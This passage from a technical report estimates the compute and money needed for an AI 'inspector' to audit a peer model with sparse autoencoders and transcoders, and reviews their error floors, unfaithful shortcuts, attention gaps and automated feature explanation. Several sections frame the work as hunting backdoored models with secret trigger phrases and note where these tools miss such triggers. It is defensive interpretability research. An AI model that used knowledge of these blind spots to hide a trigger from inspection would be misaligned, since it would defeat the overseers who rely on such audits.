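Below about 3 million features, recording takes more compute than fitting. Above that, fitting quickly comes to take most of the compute, because its compute grows with the square of the number of features. The CLT in the last row would be quite coarse, with only about 490,000 features per layer.

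Memory is another constraint. Training normally stores each weight along with two running averages that the training algorithm uses to adjust it. At 4 bytes per number, the billion-feature SAE would need about 170 TB, the memory of more than 2,000 H100s.

Adding chips can shorten training only so far, because each training step depends on the one before it. With batches of 4,096 tokens, the size used for Gemma Scope's SAEs, 500 billion tokens take 122 million steps. If each step took 45 milliseconds, the time Lieberum and colleagues report for a much smaller SAE, the run would last about 64 days and occupy roughly 16,000 H100s. To finish sooner, the inspector would need faster steps or larger batches. Larger batches may produce a worse dictionary, and nobody knows how much worse at this scale.

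### What Google's public dictionaries took

Google DeepMind has published the largest open collections of dictionaries, which show how much training it takes to cover every layer of a model. Gemma Scope, from July 2024, contains more than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2, with a combined total of more than 30 million features. The SAEs cover every layer of the 2B and 9B models, at three places per layer, and a few layers of the 27B model. Each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

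Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of dictionaries, used over 20% of the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), according to Lieberum and colleagues. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so Gemma Scope took at least 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 35,000 H100-hours. Google DeepMind's 2024 announcement of the collection gives the compute as about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B. The researchers saved about 20 pebibytes (22 PB) of activations.

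That compute produced dictionaries with modest coverage. At most places in the 9B model, the largest dictionary has about 131,000 features. If the frequency threshold from Claude 3 Sonnet holds for Gemma, that dictionary would miss most concepts rarer than one in 131,000 tokens. Only three layers have a dictionary with a million features. The researchers also trained several versions of each SAE with different numbers of active features, over 2,000 SAEs in all, so an inspector who knew which version to train would need less compute.

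Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers five Gemma 3 models with between 270 million and 27 billion weights. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the project stored about 110 PB of data and trained more than 1 trillion dictionary weights. That is more than 20 times the combined weights of the five models, which total about 44 billion.

Even so, the researchers trained CLTs only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion weights. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper on the collection, explains that the number of weights in a CLT grows with the square of the number of layers. For the larger models, the researchers trained dictionaries that connect four selected layers. An inspector that wanted a CLT for a trillion-parameter model would go far beyond what Google has published.

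### Ways to reduce the compute

Most of the arithmetic in training a dictionary involves inactive features, which contribute nothing. Mudide and colleagues break each training step of an SAE into six main computations: running the encoder, running the decoder, and four calculations of how to adjust the SAE. By the rule above, each takes about a sixth of the total. The encoder has to process every feature to determine which ones are active. The other five computations need only the active features, perhaps 100 out of a billion. Gao and colleagues wrote sparse kernels, low-level routines that skip the inactive features in these five. If the five took no time, the billion-feature SAE would take 4 million H100-hours instead of 24 million.

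Sparse kernels help CLTs more, because nearly all of a CLT's weights are in its decoders. Ameisen and colleagues did not use them but estimated that they could reduce the compute by a factor of up to half the number of layers, which is about 30 for Kimi K2. McDougall and colleagues used a version of them for Gemma Scope 2 and found that the compute grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers rather than to its square.

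Draye and colleagues tested a CLT decoder that skips inactive features. With eight features per dimension of the model, it was faster than decoding every feature only when fewer than about 20 features were active per token. With 32 features per dimension, it was faster up to about 100 active features. The speedup should therefore be larger for very large dictionaries than for the small ones tested so far. Skipping features does not shrink the dictionary, so the memory problem remains.

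With sparse kernels, the encoder accounts for most of the remaining arithmetic. Mudide and colleagues reduce this work with Switch SAEs, which divide the dictionary into smaller SAEs called experts. A small router sends each token's activations to one expert, so with 64 experts the encoder does about a 64th of the work. On GPT-2 small, a Switch SAE often matched the reconstruction error of an ordinary SAE with about a tenth of the compute.

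A Switch SAE needs more features than an ordinary one to reach the same error, partly because several experts learn the same feature. Close duplicates made up 5% to 10% of the features. It also worked worse on MLP outputs, which transcoders have to predict. The researchers measured how much of the model's performance survives when the dictionary's approximation replaces the real activations. In one early layer of GPT-2, this fell from 89% to 70% for the MLP output but stayed above 99% for the residual stream. The saving is therefore more credible for SAEs on the residual stream than for transcoders.

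Low-precision training stores numbers in fewer bits. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* (chanind-goodfire) tested eleven combinations of precision on small models from Google and Alibaba. For a dictionary of 262,144 features, 16-bit weights and 8-bit running averages used 45% of the memory of full precision and ran 1.41 times as fast. These settings, combined with recomputing some intermediate results instead of storing them, made it possible to train a million features on a single H100.

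Storing the running averages in 8 bits caused no loss of quality on a standard benchmark of 113 tasks. But on the tokens that start a text, where activations are unusually large, the reconstruction error was 23 times that of full precision. The researcher had deliberately left those tokens out of the training data to test unusual inputs. Stochastic rounding, which rounds numbers up or down at random so that small adjustments survive on average, reduced the error to about twice that of full precision and made each step only 1.6% longer. Ordinary benchmarks can miss failures like this, so an inspector looking for rare mechanisms should check for them.

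An inspector can also start from dictionaries it already has. McDougall and colleagues first trained ordinary dictionaries for each layer, then combined them as a starting point for their multi-layer dictionaries. Joining them all produced many copies of the same concept at different layers, so they went through the layers in order and skipped features that closely resembled ones already chosen. Further training changed the chosen features only moderately, which suggests they were a good starting point. The method shortened training, but the paper doesn't report by how much.

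The same researchers adapted dictionaries from each base Gemma model to its chat version with some extra training. If a peer is a fine-tuned version of a model that someone has already analysed, an inspector might reuse most of the earlier work. But the inspector could then miss features that exist only in the new version, which may be the ones it cares about.

CLTs may have substitutes that take less compute to train. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) train one dictionary per layer, working backwards from the last, so that the active features at each layer predict the active features at the next. On Gemma 2 2B, this took 12.3 hours on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, compared with 8.2 hours for ordinary SAEs and 34.4 for a CLT. The gap with CLTs should widen in deeper models, because this method doesn't need a separate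 decoder for every later layer. However, it connects only neighbouring layers, and the evidence comes almost entirely from models with fewer than 3 billion weights.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest another substitute, which they have not tested, in which all features share one set of matrices for carrying information between layers instead of each having its own decoders. For the 30-million-feature CLT on Kimi K2, this would reduce the number of weights from 6.9 trillion to about 0.5 trillion.

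If the savings from sparse kernels, Switch SAEs and low precision multiplied perfectly, the billion-feature SAE would need about 280,000 H100-hours instead of 24 million:

24 million ÷ 6 ÷ 10 ÷ 1.41 ≈ 280,000

That is about 17% of the compute used to train Kimi K2, for one layer. Nobody has shown that the savings combine this well. The tenfold saving from Switch SAEs was measured on dictionaries thousands of times smaller, and real jobs often run at less than half the peak speed. Between 280,000 and several million H100-hours per layer seems more likely.

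### Neurons as a cheaper alternative

Some dictionaries may mostly duplicate what the model's own neurons already show. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They looked for features whose reading and writing directions both closely matched those of a single neuron. These "neuron features" were a minority of each dictionary but accounted for around half or more of all feature activity in the later layers.

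They then trained transcoders of different sizes on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, twice each from different random starts, and counted the features that appeared both times. A dictionary of 32,000 features had 9,800 of these reproducible features, and one of a million had only 22,000, about twice as many for a dictionary 32 times larger. The layer has 20,480 neuron directions, counting strong positive and strong negative activity separately, and roughly half of the reproducible features in the largest dictionary were neuron features.

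This result weakens the case for training transcoders with a billion features. If most of the extra features depend on the random initialization, an inspector could spend millions of H100-hours on features that are partly arbitrary. Some of these features may still usefully describe real activity, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features cover nearly the same region of activation space in every run. More training text might raise the number of reproducible features, as Ghosh and colleagues found in their experiments.

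Neurons also have the practical advantage of needing no training. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons at each layer of Gemma 3 4B and fitted a linear correction. The simplified model predicted the original model's next tokens better than one built from transcoders, though it reproduced the activations less accurately.

Transcoders did better than neurons on narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers found the transcoder feature and the neuron that best indicated the phrase. The feature was most active on the phrase itself in 76% of cases, while the neuron almost never was. An inspector that relied on neurons alone might therefore miss a narrow concept such as a rare trigger phrase.

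Mixture-of-experts models may narrow the gap because they have so many neurons. In Google's mixture-of-experts model Gemma 4 26B A4B, the best neuron was most active on the phrase in 20% of cases. Kimi K2 probably has about 48 million neurons, or 800,000 per layer, assuming that nearly all of its weights belong to its experts and that each neuron uses three sets of 7,168 weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders with fewer than four times as many features as the layer has neurons. For Kimi K2, that minimum is more than 3 million features per layer. They conclude that, in practice, researchers should not use transcoders on mixture-of-experts models.

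The evidence doesn't fully support this advice. All 13 transcoders came from models without experts, and the work on mixture-of-experts models was preliminary. The study also focused on single-layer transcoders, so it doesn't show that residual-stream SAEs are unnecessary. An early look at two CLTs was discouraging, though, because the more a feature used its connections to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. The researchers therefore suspected that these connections, which account for most of a CLT's training compute, do not reflect what the model computes.

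If neurons turn out to be good enough for analyzing MLPs, the inspector would avoid the most compute-intensive part of building transcoders. The inspector would still have to explain the neurons, and Kimi K2 has nearly 100 million candidates if strong positive and negative activity are counted separately.

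## Measuring what the dictionaries miss

Even a very large dictionary reproduces a model's activations only approximately. Before using millions of H100-hours on a billion-feature dictionary for one layer of Kimi K2, an inspector needs to know what the dictionary would miss and whether more compute would recover it. Published measurements suggest that more compute recovers some of the missing activity very slowly and may never recover the rest.

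### Three ways to measure the error

The simplest measure compares the real activations with the dictionary's version of them:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) ÷ (average of ‖x − m‖²)

As before, x is a token's activations, x̂ is the dictionary's approximation, and m is the mean of the activations over all tokens. A dictionary that always returned the mean would score 0%, and a perfect one would score 100%. Suppose a layer has only two numbers per token, with a mean of (0, 0), and the dictionary returns (3, 2) for a token whose activations are (3, 4). The squared error is 4 and the squared distance from the mean is 25, so 4 ÷ 25, or 16%, of the variation is unexplained for that token. In Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer, the dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained explained at least 65% of the variance, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token.

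Variance explained counts all activity equally, but the model may depend heavily on a small part of it. Researchers therefore also replace one layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, let the later layers run as usual, and measure how much worse the model predicts text. The measure is the loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the probability falls from 50% to 40%, the loss rises from 0.69 to 0.92.

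Such a rise is hard to judge on its own, so researchers often compare it with the rise caused by setting the layer's activations to zero. Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the intact model, 2.2 with the dictionary spliced in, and 12.0 with the activations at zero. The dictionary then recovers 9.8 of the 10 points of added loss, or 98%. But setting a layer to zero nearly destroys the model, so even a poor dictionary scores well.

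Gao and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, often called effective compute, which is the training compute of a language model that would predict text as well as the spliced model does. If a model trained with a tenth of the original model's compute also has a loss of 2.2, the dictionary's effective compute is 10%. Their dictionary of 16 million features, spliced into a single layer of GPT-4, recovered 98.2% of the loss by the zeroing measure, but its effective compute was only 10% of GPT-4's.

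A dictionary of the same quality for Kimi K2 would leave a model equivalent to one trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly the amount used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Training methods have improved since then, so the result would predict text better than GPT-3 did, but it would still be much weaker than the peer the inspector wants to understand.

### Whether more compute closes the gap

Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries on GPT-4 with different amounts of compute and fitted a curve to the share of variance left unexplained:

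unexplained share = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

C is the compute used to train the dictionary, as a fraction of the compute used to train GPT-4. The 0.09 is the fraction of variance that would stay unexplained with any amount of compute. Halving the rest of the unexplained variance takes about 3,800 times as much compute. If the trend held far beyond the runs that produced it, a dictionary trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would leave about 15% of the variance unexplained. With 100 times as much, it would leave 13%.

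The height of the floor is uncertain. In a second fit by the same researchers, for dictionaries trained until they stopped improving, the floor is about 20% with 32 active features per token and 16% with 512. Allowing more active features would therefore lower the floor, but an inspector would have to account for more features on every token.

The floor might consist of rare features that the fit does not predict, or of activity that this kind of dictionary cannot represent. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to separate the two. They fitted a linear map to predict a dictionary's error, which they called "dark matter", from the original activations. They called the part the map predicts linear error and the remainder nonlinear error.

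The measurements come from one middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, using public dictionaries with 16,000 to 1 million features and about 60 features active per token. Nonlinear error stayed at about 12% of the variance at every dictionary size. Total error fell as the dictionaries grew, following the curve 0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317), where W is the number of features. The table gives values from this curve, with the last two rows extrapolated.

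| Features in the dictionary | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|
| 16,000 | 31% |
| 1 million | 22% |
| 1 billion | 19% |
| Unlimited | 18.6% |

Going from a million to a billion features would raise the compute needed to fit a dictionary for one layer of Kimi K2 from about 24 H100-hours to about 24 million. If Kimi K2 followed the same curve as Gemma, the larger dictionary would explain another 3% of the variance. It would still be worth having for its rare features, which barely affect the variance explained because that figure is averaged over all tokens.

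Several tests suggest that nonlinear error isn't just made up of features that larger dictionaries would learn. Engels and colleagues trained new dictionaries on each part of the error. The dictionary for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable in an automated test. A more thorough search for the best features to activate on each token reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part. Both kinds of error worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the inspector can't dismiss nonlinear error as harmless noise.

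The evidence for a fixed floor is weaker at other layers. At four layers outside the middle of the Gemma models, nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, though there were few dictionaries to compare.

Zaher and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for an error floor. A few active features can only combine into a flat region, so they fit a curved surface imperfectly. The researchers trained dictionaries on 150 artificial surfaces to separate the effects of dimension and curvature. The number of dimensions mostly determined how fast the error fell as dictionaries grew, while curvature mostly determined how much error the largest dictionary left. The dictionaries reproduced flat surfaces almost perfectly. These results suggest that a design able to represent curves directly might get below the floor, while simply enlarging the dictionary would gain little. But the largest dictionaries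 had only 4,096 features, and the researchers leave open whether the floor would persist at unlimited size.

They also found that extra features helped least in the middle and final layers of the Gemma models. An inspector that measured the compute for one easy layer of Kimi K2 and multiplied it by 61 could therefore underestimate the compute needed to reach a given accuracy in every layer.

### Replacing every layer at once

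A complete analysis needs dictionaries that work together. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by substituting a CLT for all the MLPs in an 18-layer research model and leaving the attention layers unchanged. With a 10-million-feature CLT, this replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts.

The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text was probably higher. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on prompts chosen for the task under study, so the two figures are not comparable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still gives a figure of about 50% for CLTs on general text.

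Small errors add up because each layer works on the flawed output of the layers before it. Suppose that replacing any one of Kimi K2's 61 layers left the next token unchanged 99% of the time, and that the layers failed independently. Replacing all of them would leave it unchanged only 54% of the time (0.99^61). Keeping 99% agreement overall would require about 99.98% per layer.

Researchers avoid this problem by analysing one prompt at a time and adding a correction, called an "error node", at every layer and token. The corrected version reproduces the original model's output exactly, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that it does so only because the error nodes make up for whatever the transcoders miss. An error node influences other parts of the attribution graph but has no causes or explanation of its own.

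Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or tokens. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that can be traced all the way from the prompt to the output. If features explain 80% of the input at each step, only 0.8³, or 51%, of the influence along a three-step path is fully explained.

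| Dictionaries for the 18-layer model, 10 million features each | Completeness score | Replacement score | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 steps |
| One transcoder per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 steps |

The difference in path length could account for nearly all of the CLT's advantage, because the CLT explains hardly more at each step than the ordinary transcoders do. For the CLT, raising 0.80 to the power 2.3 gives 0.60. For the ordinary transcoders, raising 0.78 to the power 3.7 gives 0.40. Both results are close to the measured replacement scores. Draye and colleagues report higher scores for CLTs on two small models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, with a replacement score of about 0.8 and completeness of 0.95.

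The dictionaries fail almost completely on some inputs, which these averages don't show. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request written in scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. They attribute this to how different the prompt was from the CLT's training text. An inspector looking for hidden behaviour would care most about unusual inputs like this one. More compute would help only if the inspector also trained its dictionaries on similar text.

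### Accurate dictionaries with the wrong features

A dictionary can reconstruct activations perfectly and still mislead. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that when activations vary along only one direction, infinitely many dictionaries reconstruct them perfectly, and two of these can have almost nothing in common. Suppose a token's activations are (10, 0, 0). The obvious dictionary has one feature pointing along the first axis. Another has the features (0.1, 0.995, 0) and (0.1, −0.995, 0), each active at strength 50. Their second components cancel, leaving (10, 0, 0). A third dictionary could use the third axis in place of the second.

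An inspector using the second dictionary might remove a feature to study what it does. This would leave about (5, −50, 0) or (5, 50, 0), a state that the model never produces, so the experiment would reveal little about the model's normal behaviour. The inspector could not detect this problem from the reconstruction error, which is already zero.

Other benchmarks meant to detect such problems are unreliable. Chanin evaluated dictionaries repeatedly as they trained on 1.5 billion tokens and found that two widely used benchmarks could give worse scores as training went on. One tests whether removing features can correct a biased classifier, and the other tests whether removing them affects only the intended classifier. Different benchmarks ranked similar dictionaries almost independently, with an average correlation of 0.08. The most reliable benchmark uses 113 datasets to test whether a few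 features are enough to classify text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, recommends keeping separate measures of reconstruction, sparsity, the ability to distinguish concepts, and the effect on the model's loss.

### Whether cross-layer transcoders learn shortcuts

A transcoder may also compute its outputs differently from the model. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to sorting algorithms, many of which produce the same sorted list by different steps. A transcoder is mechanistically faithful if it follows the model's own steps.

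*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 ICML paper, argues that CLTs are prone to skipping steps. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand to compute a logical formula with four yes-or-no inputs, a, b, c and d. The first layer works out whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d. The second layer checks whether both are true. A CLT trained on the network reproduced every output, but all its active features were at the first layer, where they worked as a lookup table from the inputs to the final answer. Someone reading the CLT would conclude that the second layer computes nothing, although the network fails without it.

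The shortcut arises because training usually penalises an active feature according to the combined length of its writing directions. A feature that writes with length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4 = 2, while four separate features, one per layer, would total 4. Training therefore favours a few early features that write the results of later steps directly, as long as the reconstruction stays accurate.

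The researchers found signs of the same bias in real models. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while a matching set of single-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence in CLT graphs came from the first two layers.

They also compared explanations of how Gemma 2 2B recites a common software licence, at the point where the next word is "sell". The CLT graph looked like pure memorisation. Ordinary transcoders showed features specific to words about selling working alongside a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs, which had no counterpart in the CLT. The general feature was also active on an invented licence, and changing it shifted the model's predictions from verbs like "publish" to forms like "publishing".

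In an online discussion of an early version of the work, readers questioned how much this matters:

- One reader argued that a single layer could compute the toy formula correctly, so a CLT that did so might be good enough. The researchers replied that a CLT's purpose is to show how the original network reached its answer, which in this case took two steps.
- Another cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and asked for a test on inputs other than yes or no. The researchers liked the idea but maintained that two mechanisms can agree on every input and still differ.
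- A third had tried something close to the researchers' proposed remedy, which adds up the lengths of a feature's writing directions separately for each layer. On CLTs for Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, it made little difference to how active features were spread across layers.

An inspector deciding whether to trust a peer has the most reason to share the second reader's concern. A CLT that uses a lookup table might match the peer on all of the CLT's training text but differ on a rare input that leads to harmful behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence from real models is indirect. Nobody knows the true circuit for the licence, and the ordinary transcoders could be the ones adding a step that the model doesn't use.

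Ameisen and colleagues measured faithfulness more directly by making the same change inside the original model and its corrected replacement, then comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancy grew in later layers. In CLTs with more features, the directions matched slightly less well and the sizes of the effects matched much less well. Adding features therefore makes a CLT better at imitating the model's outputs without making its mechanism more faithful, which is the strongest evidence that compute alone won't close the gap.

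### Why attention moves information

Transcoders replace only the MLPs, not the attention layers. Ameisen and colleagues build their attribution graphs by holding fixed which earlier tokens the model attended to on a given prompt, so the graphs show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it.

The omission can remove the most important step from an explanation. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with the word "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" because it attends to the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" contributed to the prediction. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature marking the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified that option as correct.

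Explaining attention takes more computation than explaining an MLP because attention depends on pairs of features. Each layer has several attention heads running in parallel, and each head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token. Features on either side can raise or lower the score. With 100 active features per token, each pair of tokens has 10,000 possible feature pairs. A 1,000-token prompt has about 500,000 pairs of tokens, so each head has about 5 billion combinations. Skipping tokens that received little attention would miss features whose role is to prevent attention. Several heads may also share one function, so studying each separately can be misleading.

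*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to explain attention through these feature pairs and add the results to attribution graphs. The problem remains open, however. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, another ICML 2026 paper, notes that researchers lack tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token. It proposes splitting the space of queries and keys into a few interpretable parts, which could remove the need to list every pair.

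A model that behaves badly only after a secret phrase may use attention to detect that phrase earlier in the text. To identify the phrase, an inspector would need to explain the model's attention as well as its features. The compute estimates for training dictionaries do not include that work.

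## Explaining the features automatically

People can explain a dictionary's features by hand, but only slowly. In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three interpretability researchers judged features and their explanations, taking between half a minute and a minute per judgement. At a minute each, the billion features that one layer of Kimi K2 might need would take about 8,000 working years.

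Language models therefore do most of the explaining. An AI inspector might not need explanations in words, which would remove the cost of this step, but the published methods and prices include them.

### From passages to a scored explanation

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a pipeline they built at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and its dictionary and saved the passages on which each feature fired. Llama 3.1 70B then read 40 passages per feature, each 32 tokens long, and wrote a short description of what the firing tokens had in common. One feature fired on words such as "return", "retreat" and "regression", and Llama described these as words for movement or change, often a return to an earlier state.

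To score an explanation, a model reads it and tries to predict where the feature fires on other passages. The several ways to run this test differ widely in price.

| Step | What the model does for each feature | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | Reads 40 passages and writes a description | $20 |
| Embedding | Measures how similar the description is to each of 100 passages | $50 |
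| Detection | Decides whether the feature fires anywhere in each of 100 passages | $588 |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens in each of 100 passages are ones on which the feature fires | $676 |
| Simulation | Predicts how strongly the feature fires on every token | $3,600 or more |

These are estimates by Paulo and colleagues, with Llama 70B in every row except embedding, which uses a much smaller model.

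Scoring costs far more than explaining because the model reads more tokens. The cost of a step is the number of tokens the model reads times the input price, plus the number it writes times the output price. To write an explanation, the model reads 40 passages, which come to about 1,300 tokens, plus instructions. For detection, it reads 17,000 tokens. About 70% of these repeat from one request to the next and could be cached, but the estimate doesn't count that saving. Simulation may not be worth paying for, since fuzzing scores agreed slightly better with human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation).

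Passages are harder to collect for rare features. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of features never fired on the 10 million tokens, so there were no passages to explain them from. For a feature that fires once in a billion tokens, collecting 40 passages takes about 40 billion tokens. Comparing one token with a billion features takes 2 × 7,168 × 1 billion, or 1.4 × 10^13, FLOP, about 220 times as much as running Kimi K2 on that token. For 40 billion tokens, this comes to about 320,000 H100-hours. The inspector could avoid most of this compute by saving passages near the end of dictionary training, which already makes the same comparisons.

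### What one feature costs

Scoring also took most of the money in a small study by Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*. They used the EleutherAI pipeline with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 540 features of Llama 3.2 1B and paid about $50, including $5 for writing explanations and $45 for detection and fuzzing. That is about 9 cents per feature, seven times the EleutherAI estimate for the same two tests with Llama.

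A more careful method has the model test its explanations with experiments. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that proposes an explanation, writes prompts that should and shouldn't make the feature fire, runs them, and revises the explanation up to four times. On 26 features, with the small model GPT-4o mini, the agent used 16,867 tokens and cost $0.0061 per feature, 34 times the cost of asking for one explanation without testing it.

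Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate from list prices that the agent would cost less than $0.13 per feature even with a frontier model. That is probably too low, because the same calculation gives $0.002 for GPT-4o mini, a third of the cost they measured. GPT-5.4, the most expensive model in their estimate, costs 67 times as much per token as GPT-4o mini, so a run as long as the one they measured would cost about $0.41 per feature.

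It is unclear how much the extra money improves the explanations. One of the agent's revisions beat the original explanation for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each feature had up to four revisions and only one original. If all five were equally good, a revision would win 80% of the time and the original 20%. With GPT-4o mini, the original won 37% of the time. The agent did fix some clear mistakes, such as an explanation that described a feature as being about technology when it fired on informal French.

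### What a billion features cost

| Method | Model | Cost per feature | Cost for one billion features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One explanation, no scoring (Paulo and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 70B | $0.0002 | $200,000 |
| One explanation, detection and fuzzing (Paulo and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 70B | $0.013 | $13 million |
| One explanation, detection and fuzzing (Andrylie and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 | $0.09 | $93 million |
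| Iterative agent, measured (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando) | GPT-4o mini | $0.006 | $6 million |
| Iterative agent, their estimate | GPT-5.4 | under $0.13 | under $130 million |
| Iterative agent, at the measured length | GPT-5.4 | $0.41 | $410 million |

The last column multiplies the cost per feature by a billion, without volume discounts. It covers one layer of Kimi K2.

At about 17,000 tokens per feature, the agent would use 17 trillion tokens on a billion features, slightly more than the 15.5 trillion on which Kimi K2 trained. If the inspector were a copy of Kimi K2, this would take 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 600,000 H100-hours, which is 36% of the compute used to train the model. Real usage would be higher. At Goodfire's recording speed, the work would take 2.7 million chip-hours, and Goodfire's model was only reading tokens. Judging by the price, the agent's model wrote nearly half of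 its tokens, and writing is slower than reading. An inspector that reasons at length before answering would also use more tokens than GPT-4o mini did.

The compute needed to explain features grows in proportion to the number of features, while the compute needed to fit a dictionary grows with the square of that number. For one layer of Kimi K2, the two are equal at about 25 million features. A smaller dictionary takes more compute to explain than to fit. At a billion features, fitting takes 40 times as much compute as explaining, unless better methods reduce the compute for fitting.

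Explaining features also splits perfectly across machines, because each feature can be explained independently. Ten thousand H100s would do 600,000 H100-hours of work in two and a half days, and 100,000 would do it in six hours. Dictionary training could still take about two months.

### Explanations that are too narrow or too broad

Explaining a billion features is therefore affordable, but many of the explanations would be wrong. In the study of 540 features, the scoring model used each explanation to predict which passages the feature fired on. It found 64% of the passages where the feature fired, and 85% of the passages it picked were correct.

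The 85% is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the test used equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages. The two figures imply that the scorer wrongly predicted firing on about 11% of the passages where the feature didn't fire. If a feature fires in one passage out of a million and its explanation has the same error rates, the scorer would predict about 110,000 firings over those million passages, at most one of them real.

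Other evidence suggests that explanations tend to be too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on "Tom" only when it follows "Hello". If every "Tom" in the sample follows "Hello", the explanation will probably leave out that condition, and the scoring test will not reveal the mistake. In an informal check, the researchers turned explanations into search patterns and compared them with the features. About half matched almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. An inspector relying on an explanation that is too broad could miss the condition that triggers harmful behaviour.

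Sometimes a feature has a reasonable explanation but doesn't fire on all the texts that fit it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activated a feature, then checked whether the feature fired on them. In a million-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features they tested had high interpretability scores. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated most of the new texts that didn't activate the features as indistinguishable from the originals.

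These gaps were more common in larger dictionaries, which suggests that a dictionary of a billion features would have more of them. The problem could be even worse for the rarest features. Tian and colleagues had to exclude 79% of the features in the million-feature dictionaries because they fired too seldom or stopped firing when the passage was shortened.

### Whether the scores can find the bad explanations

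An inspector can't rely on scores alone to discard bad explanations, because a high score doesn't always mean that the scorer used the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. A rule that ignored the explanation and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked was right 97.9% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the language models used as scorers. (Both figures average the accuracy on firing and non-firing passages, so guessing gives 50%.) The rule works because the software cuts each firing passage so that the token where the feature fires most strongly falls in the middle.

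Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code and found no clear sign that the flaw changed which features scored best, but the inspector should still check that its scorer does better with the real explanation than with one taken from another feature. A commercial model called Jev passed this check on passages cut at random positions. The correlation between predicted and real activity was 0.33 with the real explanations and 0.01 with shuffled ones. Jev chooses among preset answers instead of writing text. Running detection with it cost $58 per 100,000 features, a tenth of the estimate for Llama.

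The scores also depend on which passages the test includes. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features from each of two models while varying the text source, the random sample of passages, the explaining model and the wording of the explanation. Together, these choices affected scores more than the type of dictionary did. With three of the four scoring methods, the ten best features on one random sample of passages overlapped with the ten best on another about as often as chance would predict. Averaging over several samples would help, but using five would take five times as much compute at the most demanding step.

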